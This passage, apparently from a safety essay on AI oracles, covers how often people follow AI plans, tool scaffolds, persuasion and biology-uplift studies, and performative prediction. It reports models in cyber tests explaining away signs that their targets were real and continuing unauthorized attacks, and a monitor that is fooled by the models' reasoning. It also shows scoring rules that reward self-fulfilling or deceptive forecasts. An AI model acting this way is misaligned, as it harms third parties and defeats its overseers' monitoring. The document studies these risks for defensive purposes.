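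Gwern's argument has done well as a forecast of what companies would sell. However, Amdahl's law also implies that the pressure to remove people is weak where their work takes up little of the total time. Suppose the hospital's plan takes sixty days, mostly because staff need notice of new shifts, and five of those days are spent on review. Removing the review would shorten the plan by only a twelfth. A hospital that drops the review anyway probably does so because its managers are short of time, or because it has come to think the review never finds anything.

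### How often the recipient follows the plan

A simple model shows how much depends on the person who receives the plan. Let *f* be the probability that the recipient follows it. Let *p* be the chance of some outcome if they do, and *q* the chance if they don't. The overall chance of the outcome is then

*f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*.

Suppose the emergency department has a 60% chance of having to close for a night if the manager follows the plan, and a 2% chance otherwise. If the manager follows nine plans in ten, the chance of a closure is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2% = 54.2%. If the manager follows one in ten, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of plans the manager follows raises the chance of a closure by 5.8 percentage points.

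At *f* = 1 the manager adds nothing. One part of the combined system searches for the action with the best predicted result, and the other carries it out. These are the two instructions Karnofsky used to define an agent, so the oracle and the recipient together are an agent, even if neither would be one alone. At *f* = 0.9 they are already close to being one, since 54.2% is not far below 60%.

This conclusion applies to plans because a search over outcomes produced them. A thermometer does not search over outcomes, so a nurse who always believes its reading does not form an agent with it.

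Experiments can measure how often people follow advice, but the average can hide how often they follow dangerous advice. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is dangerous. At one hospital, the manager follows 90% of the good plans and 90% of the dangerous ones. At another, the manager follows 90.8% of the good plans and only 10% of the dangerous ones. Both managers follow about 90% of plans overall, so a survey would show no difference between them. Yet when a dangerous plan arrives, the chance of a closure is 54.2% at the first hospital and 7.8% at the second. A safety argument depends on the value of *f* for dangerous plans, but these may be too rare in ordinary use to measure it.

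This is also a problem for Karnofsky's suggestion that people might automate more after a run of successes. Fifty good plans are evidence that the system usually produces good plans, but they are much weaker evidence that the reviewer would have stopped a bad one, because the reviewer never had to stop one.

A low *f* offers less protection when many people receive the same answer. If a thousand hospitals receive the dangerous plan and one in ten follows it, the model predicts 78 closures, compared with 20 if nobody had received it.

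The wording of a plan can change *f*, which in the model so far depends only on the recipient. Suppose there are two plans for the same goal. The first would succeed 60% of the time if followed, but it is hard to believe, so only half of managers follow it. The second would succeed 50% of the time if followed, and it is so persuasive that 90% follow it. If the chance of success without a plan is 2%, giving the first plan leads to success 31% of the time and giving the second 45.2%. A tool that scores plans by how often they would succeed if followed will display the first. A system that scores its answers by what happens after it gives them will display the second, and will have learned to favor persuasive plans even though nobody asked for that.

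The arithmetic also assumes that a manager follows all of a plan or none of it. Managers often skip steps, and following half a plan can be worse than following all of it or ignoring it. If step 9 is safe only because step 31 comes later, a cautious manager who stops at step 20 to check how things are going leaves the danger from step 9 in place.

### When the recipient is a program

A program that receives a plan from the oracle carries out every step, as long as the plan is in the right format. It does this even if the oracle has misunderstood the request, unless somebody has written a check that stops it.

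Developers commonly connect a language model to such a program in one of two ways. The scaffold may run the model's text directly as code, as with the hospital's script, or it may offer the model a list of tools, which are operations the model can request by name. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the second arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available, and the model decides when to request one. The model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result.

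Suppose the model writes a request to the tool "move_shift" to transfer nurse 14 from Tuesday morning to Tuesday evening. In a chat window, this text answers a question about what such a request would look like. If a scaffold carries out the model's requests, the same text moves the nurse to the evening shift. As with the script, the output is identical in both cases. A developer could therefore truthfully say of almost any AI agent on the market that the model only outputs text, so that fact is weak evidence that a system is safe.

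The key factor is whether anything can refuse the request before the software acts on it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and use them on its own. It adds that a human should always be able to deny a request. In such technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. The protocol uses "must" for certain data fields that accompany every request, but only "should" for the human's ability to deny it, and it lets developers design the interaction as they like. Two products that comply with the protocol could therefore have very different values of *f*.

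People can also be wrong about which kind of recipient they have connected. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. They alternated between reasoning and tool calls with no human turns in between, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

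If the simulation had been sealed as intended, the same requests would have harmed nobody outside it. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continuing their tasks. For the incident that worried Anthropic most, researchers reran the model from various points with clearer signs that it was not in a simulation. It continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns of that case it continued.

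In these incidents, the developers' description of where the models' output went was false, and nobody noticed for some time. The models were agents by design, so these are not examples of an oracle escaping, but the same could happen to a system that its owners believe only answers questions. Somebody may have connected its output to a program for a trial and forgotten to disconnect it, or another team may be using its answers as input to their own software.

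Automatic checks can refuse harmful requests in place of a human, but not consistently. Anthropic tested whether a filter from one of its coding products, which examines each proposed action before it runs, would have intervened in three of the incidents. It would have denied 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and only 7% in the third, perhaps because that run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. In the model's terms, the filter's *f* was low for harmful requests that looked harmful and high for those that looked routine.

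### What makes a plan checkable

Plans are easier to check when the system gives reasons that the reader can compare with other evidence. The hospital can use its invoices to check a claim that temporary doctors cost 40% more per shift, but it would struggle to check a claim that the plan will improve morale.

Anthropic's investigation tested how a model's reasoning affects a reviewer's judgment. In the most serious incident, the model maintained in its reasoning that everything was simulated. An automated monitor that could read this reasoning along with the actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had put the harm into words, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. A careful hospital would therefore ask one person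 to read the plan with its reasons and another to read only the steps.

The reasons should also cover what the plan gives up. Gwern passes on a warning from Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people or present the plan in its most attractive light. Karnofsky's idea of showing the other high-scoring actions helps with this. If the runner-up keeps two more nurses on Saturday nights but makes the average wait three minutes longer, the manager can see that the winning plan shortens the wait by giving up those two nurses.

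Reversible steps need less checking in advance, because the hospital can try them and undo them if they don't work. It can move two nurses to the evening shift and move them back within a week or so, but if it ends its contract with the agency, the agency may refuse to renew it. A sensible plan would change the shifts first and wait for the results before acting on the contract. This order provides the feedback that Karnofsky wanted, although it cannot undo any harm done during the trial.

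The hospital can also approve a plan in stages. The manager might authorize the first eight steps, compare the resulting waiting times with the oracle's prediction, and then decide about the rest. If the prediction was badly wrong, there is less reason to trust the remaining thirty-two steps. The manager should still see all forty steps at the start, since otherwise nobody would notice that step 9 relies on step 31. Each stage should leave the hospital in a state it could safely remain in, so that the manager can withhold approval for the next. If a program carries out the plan, the scaffold has to enforce the pauses, because the program will not stop after step 8 on its own.

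### Single answers and whole conversations

A manager can end up following a plan without ever asking for one. Suppose a hospital manager asks the oracle each morning what to do next, and it replies with a single small step. After forty mornings, the hospital has carried out the whole plan. Each answer was short and easy to check, and most of the steps were reversible, but no one ever approved the overall direction. Capping the length of each answer would not have prevented this.

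If the oracle works out each step afresh from the current state of the hospital, the steps may not form a larger plan. If it is working towards a result it settled on weeks ago, each morning's answer is part of a plan that the manager is carrying out. The manager cannot tell which is happening from any one answer. Bostrom thought that it could matter a great deal which questions people put to an oracle, in what order, and how they pass on the answers. After following thirty-nine good suggestions, the manager is also unlikely to check the fortieth carefully.

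This suggests judging the whole conversation, but a reviewer who reads all of it may also absorb its assumptions. Anthropic found something similar when it showed separate copies of one model the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident, after hours of treating everything as an exercise.

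The hospital therefore needs two kinds of review. Every few weeks, somebody should read the complete record of questions and answers and compare the department with how it was at the start, because only this review will reveal a drift towards empty Saturday shifts. Before any step that would be hard to undo, the manager should ask a colleague who has seen none of the conversation whether the step looks like a good idea.

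## Evidence on whether people follow AI answers and what the answers add

Researchers can't measure how often hospital managers would follow a dangerous plan, because a working hospital gets too few of them. They can instead ask people questions with known answers, show them an AI's advice, and count how often they accept it when it is wrong.

### How often people accept wrong advice

People over-relied on automated aids before chatbots existed, a problem psychologists call automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes its history. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to limited attention, since people tend to skip their own check when they have a lot to do. A systematic review in 2012, mostly of software that advises doctors, documented how often people over-relied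 on it and what reduced the problem. Unlike most of those aids, language models give fluent reasons for their advice, which makes it more credible.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

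When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64% of the time. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. These rates are the values of *f* for good and bad advice in the following-probability model. They differ, so physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. Physicians did much worse when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, abandoning their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

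The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result complicates the advice to make an oracle give reasons that people can check. If a hospital asks the oracle for supporting invoices, its managers will probably object less often, including sometimes when the oracle is wrong. The physicians also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the study can't show how well doctors would resist bad advice if they read it first.

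Two studies of pathologists produced smaller figures, partly because they used a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

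The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), was a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. They adopted a harmful wrong answer in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled them in 10% of the cases where it could have. The 10% is the relevant figure for a safety argument, because the 0.2% would be low for any AI that is rarely wrong, even if its users accepted every answer.

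People also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but the doctor and the AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. Such results weaken the case for the human step that Gwern expected companies to drop. If the doctor doesn't improve average accuracy, a hospital has to justify keeping the doctor by pointing to the rare bad answers a doctor would stop.

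### Learning when to distrust an adviser

The hospital manager uses the same oracle every day and might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, the first with 123 students. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The AI was always right for one group, always wrong for another, and right half the time for a third.

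When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Trust was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw the AI make mistakes. In the experiment that compared AI with human advisers, participants trusted the AI more than the humans (83% versus 65%).

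The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a preliminary test with two options per question, people got 47% right, about what guessing would give. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to help them resist the AI's answers, and an experienced manager might do better. Five conversations also gave them little time to learn how reliable the AI was. But a hospital manager rarely gets feedback as clear as theirs. If waiting times improve after a change to the rota, the manager can't easily tell whether the oracle was right or fewer people fell ill that month.

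### Handing over judgment in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people hand over decisions of their own accord, rather than how they respond to advice supplied in an experiment. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, protected users' privacy by having language models sort the conversations. They looked for conversations in which the user might form false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions and write the words that carried them out.

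Severe cases of each pattern occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. The AI supplied the exact wording and told them how many hours to wait before sending each message, and they apparently sent the text with little or no change. These users were much like the manager who asks the oracle every morning what to do next. Some later regretted messages they had sent and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

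The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They think the true rate is higher, because somebody who regrets following advice has little reason to tell the chatbot. A transcript also can't show whether a user sent the message. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over months of use.

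Users gave conversations with these patterns a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on users' ratings could therefore favor answers that encourage people to hand over their judgment, even if no developer wanted that.

### Persuasion by AI and by skilled humans

An AI could also get people to follow it more often by arguing well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

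The 56 debaters in the first experiment had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive.

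The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers restricted it to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's. Without the restriction, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Early writers on oracles proposed limiting an oracle's output to make manipulation harder, and this result gives their proposal some support.

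The accuracy of information mattered less than its quantity. The proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study, where the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

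The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than closing a ward.

These effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Even so, a change of mind that lasts a week may give a hospital enough time to approve a plan.

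### Why covert persuasion did so little

Participants in those experiments had agreed to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

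Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world.

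The covert chatbot could argue its view only when the topic came up, so eight weeks of use may have included very little argument. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble changing views on a subject its users seldom raise. It is weaker evidence about an oracle that people consult on the same decision it might try to influence. A manager who asks which shift could lose two nurses, for example, has already raised the subject.

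An oracle may change the manager's mind even if it has no goal of persuading. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When the AI had no instruction to persuade but could supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the version told to persuade. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

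*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. That instruction would not stop an oracle from misleading people with true facts, such as one statistic picked out of a hundred for the conclusion it suggests.

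Evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions were less persuaded on all 60 political issues tested, whereas a simple label made little difference. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The exact instructions may have worked better than a general warning, or people may react differently to conspiracy theories and policy questions. Either way, a developer can't warn users about an aim that the model picked up in training without anyone knowing.

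### Plans on paper and work in the laboratory

Someone who already wants to cause harm doesn't need persuading, so the ability an AI's answers add matters more. This is called uplift, and it means how much more a person can do with the answers than with the other sources available. Most uplift trials have been in biology, and AI companies use the results to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

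The easiest way to measure what AI answers add is to grade what people write with and without them. In an early OpenAI trial, participants used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 to answer questions about creating a biological threat. According to *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' answers by 0.25.

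Anthropic ran a more demanding version in 2025, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon (Future of Life Institute, *Human uplift trials*, 2025). One group used only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one unusually able participant could noticeably change the ratio.

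The largest trial of hands-on work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the research organization Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

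Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

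The laboratory participants could also use Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so more capable models do not explain why Anthropic's figure was higher. The two kinds of trial measure different things. When the task is to produce a plan, a model can write most of it, and the participant can submit it without understanding it. In the laboratory, participants had to notice when the model was wrong and then do the physical work themselves. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

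The length of the studies may also explain part of the difference. An AI that finds information quickly gives its user a large advantage in a two-day writing exercise. Over eight weeks, people with only a search engine can find much of the same information, and both groups depend on skills that can't be learned by reading. On one of the core tasks, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, a lead that would matter far less in an eight-week trial than in a two-day one.

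An experiment on computer-based biology tasks fits this explanation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices using only the internet. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy increased by a factor of roughly three and a half. However, novices with AI did no better on the one test that required long written answers, so AI does not guarantee a large uplift even when a task is done entirely in writing.

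Plan-scored trials can also understate uplift. Suppose a job has ten steps and a person has a 75% chance of getting each one right. If an AI raises this to 80%, the average score rises only from 7.5 to 8 out of 10 when each step is marked separately. But the chance of getting all ten right nearly doubles, from 5.6% to 10.7%. A trial would need very many participants to detect that change, because most people would fail in both groups.

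The Active Site trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. The result makes a very large benefit for typical novices unlikely. However, Anthropic's figure of 2.53 falls just inside the plausible range for a typical task, so the two trials do not strictly contradict each other.

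Typical novices may also be the wrong people to study. If one person in a thousand could use an AI to do something exceptionally dangerous, a group of 77 would have about a 93% chance of including no such person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The Active Site trial found no sign that more experienced participants gained more, but almost all of its participants were near the bottom of its experience scale. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Either step might stop a real attacker, or might be where an AI helps most.

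Results also go out of date quickly. The participants used models from summer 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer errors on the biology tasks where those models often failed. Repeating a trial like this takes months, so companies often assess written plans instead. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical biological attack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, access to equipment or whether the plans would work, and that the result was not statistically significant.

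Reflection compared its model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. This is a reasonable way to measure what a new release adds when people can already use Kimi K3. But if each of five successive models makes people 20% more capable than the one before, every company can truthfully report a small uplift, while people end up about two and a half times as capable as they were at the start.

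## Answers that change the outcome they predict

People react to forecasts as well as to plans and arguments. For example, a printed forecast of long waits can keep patients at home. This is a safety problem when developers reward an oracle only for accuracy, because the oracle can then earn more reward either by learning about the world or by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

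### Performative prediction and fixed points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The term "performative prediction" comes from Austin's "performative utterance", according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The fit is loose because a forecast, unlike a promise, has an effect only through how people react to it. A forecast that nobody reads changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in holding that performative predictions occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Its description does cover most of what a hospital manager would ask an oracle.

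Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event once people have heard a forecast of *p*. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public prediction was impossible, but two papers proved him wrong in 1954, according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026). For a single probability, the proof is simple. The true chance is at least 0% when the forecast is 0%, and at most 100% when the forecast is 100%. If the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the forecast and the true chance must be equal at some point.

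They may be equal in several places, and then more than one forecast would come true.

### A bank run that improves the score

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. If the paper prints a forecast of 5%, most readers leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 5%. If it prints 97%, readers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 97%. Both forecasts are fixed points, so either would be accurate once printed.

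Developers usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. A common one is the squared error. If a run happens, the error is the square of the difference between the forecast and 1, and if not, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and 0. Lower is better. The expected errors are

- for the 5% forecast, 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475;
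- for the 97% forecast, 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.0291.

The forecast that causes the run has an expected error almost 40% lower. The scoring rule isn't faulty in itself, but here it is applied to a forecast that affects the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't do this, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

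Selecting for accuracy can favor an oracle whose forecasts cause bank runs, even if the oracle has no aim of harming banks. Suppose the developers try two versions of it, each on 100 such banks. Forecasting a 5% chance of a run leads to about 5 runs, and forecasting 97% leads to about 97. The second version has the smaller average error, so developers who select on that measure will keep it, although it ruined about 97 banks. Its forecasts are then actions under the selection test, regardless of how the model works internally. Consequence-invariant training rules out this way of choosing between versions.

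Comparing the forecasts with what happened would not reveal the problem, because a 97% forecast is perfectly calibrated if runs follow it 97 times in a hundred. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape the data while no efficient test can tell their predictions from the true outcomes. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that an oracle isn't influencing the outcomes it predicts.

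The score favors outcomes that are close to certain, whether or not they are disasters. If the alarming forecast had raised the chance of a run only to 90%, its expected error would have been 0.09, and the calm forecast would have scored better. Rewarding accuracy would then have protected the bank, but only because the outcome happened to be more predictable after the calm forecast.

### Whether a better score would help

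Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that an oracle scored this way usually would not report a fixed point at all. Their example is also a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under their assumption about how people react to the forecast, a forecast of 100% makes the true chance of a run about 95%, for an expected squared error of 0.054. An honest forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. The 100% forecast gets the best score, although it overstates the risk of a run and causes most of that risk.

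The same can happen when only one forecast would be correct. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends slightly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of 72.2% heads would be exactly right. A forecast of 75% moves the true chance of heads to 72.5% and has a slightly lower expected error, 0.2000 against 0.2006, because moving the chance further from 50% reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

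Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases, each with five possible outcomes, to see how large such errors might be. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. The simulated reactions were very simple, so this figure is weak evidence about real markets, but it suggests that the problem does not depend on a contrived example.

For yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how sharply people react to a forecast, some scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. But such a rule must penalize the same small misstatement vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical for training a model or paying a person. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even a suitable rule makes the forecaster prefer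 either the highest or the lowest fixed point, which in the bank's case could be the run.

Developers can instead stop rewarding the model for its influence. They record what happened after the last forecast, train the model to match those results as if the forecast had not affected them, publish a new forecast and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the model eventually stops changing if people don't react too strongly to changes in it and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. The model then predicts as well as it can, given the outcomes its own predictions produce. But the final forecast can depend on the first one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a first forecast just under 60% drifts down to 10% with retraining, and one just over 60% drifts up to 90%. The score no longer favors a run, but an unlucky first forecast could still lead to one.

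### Advice about which project to choose

Accuracy scores cause more trouble when the forecasts guide a decision, because the decision determines which forecasts anyone can check. Suppose a hospital can fund project A, which has a 60% chance of success, or project B, which has a 5% chance. The manager asks an expert for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one, and scores the expert's forecast for that project against its outcome.

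If the expert is honest, the manager funds A, and the expert's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert claims that A has only a 4% chance and reports B honestly, the manager funds B, and the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Lying cuts the expert's expected error by about four-fifths, but it leads the manager to fund the worse option. Nobody discovers the lie, because A is never carried out.

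Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks an option, and the organizers cancel all trades on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical company that uses such a market to choose between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is one-third.

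An honest correction would make the company choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because the forecast for wind needed no improvement. If the trader corrects the forecast for solar but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse project, and pays the trader for the correction.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem for a single expert in 2010. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), they showed that no symmetric scoring rule, roughly one that treats all options alike, fully solves it if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues found that honest forecasts require the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, even those that look hopeless. The score must also be divided by the probability that the chosen option would be chosen, as *Decision Market Based Learning For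 Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains, so that the results of unlikely choices count for more.

Suppose the manager funds the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. An honest expert's expected penalty is then

0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475 / 0.05) = 0.2875.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing which project the manager prefers. Claiming that A has a 4% chance would raise the expected penalty to 0.6011, because the manager would still fund A one time in twenty, and the expert would then receive a large penalty for the lie.

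Keeping the expert honest this way lowers the hospital's chance of success from 60% to 57.25%. If the manager funded the worse project only once in a thousand decisions, the loss would be tiny, but the score for that choice would be multiplied by 1,000, so an expert's pay or a model's training would depend largely on a few rare results. The manager must also fund the worse project whenever chance selects it, since an expert who expects the manager to back out can lie safely. This is tolerable when the worse option only wastes money, but not when it means closing the hospital's emergency department, even once in a thousand decisions.

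Chen and colleagues also consider asking the expert only for a recommendation and paying according to the result. An expert who gets a bonus if the project succeeds will recommend A, and the manager can follow the advice every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a similar conclusion, which Oesterheld and colleagues summarize by saying that the score has to align in some sense with what the decision maker wants.

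Paying a human consultant for results is sensible, but developers who reward an oracle for the results of its recommendations are training an agent. They have given up the original idea of a system that only answers questions. They also need a reward that reflects everything the hospital cares about, and the oracle was supposed to let them postpone that problem.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids both the gambling and the bonus by making two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score. For each project, the manager believes the most favorable forecast. If one forecaster reports only a 4% chance of success for A, a rival can report 60%, and the manager will fund A. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chances may get B funded, but will probably lose points to the rival when B fails. The paper proves that in any equilibrium the manager chooses the best project. In practice, the rival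 can correct a low forecast for A only if it knows A's merits, and two copies of the same model may both overlook them.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In all these examples, the answer affects the result that the developers or the manager later use to score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs for oracles with an incentive to influence such results in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could escape its confinement by giving at least one of its possible answers.

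Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anybody will read the answer.
3. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
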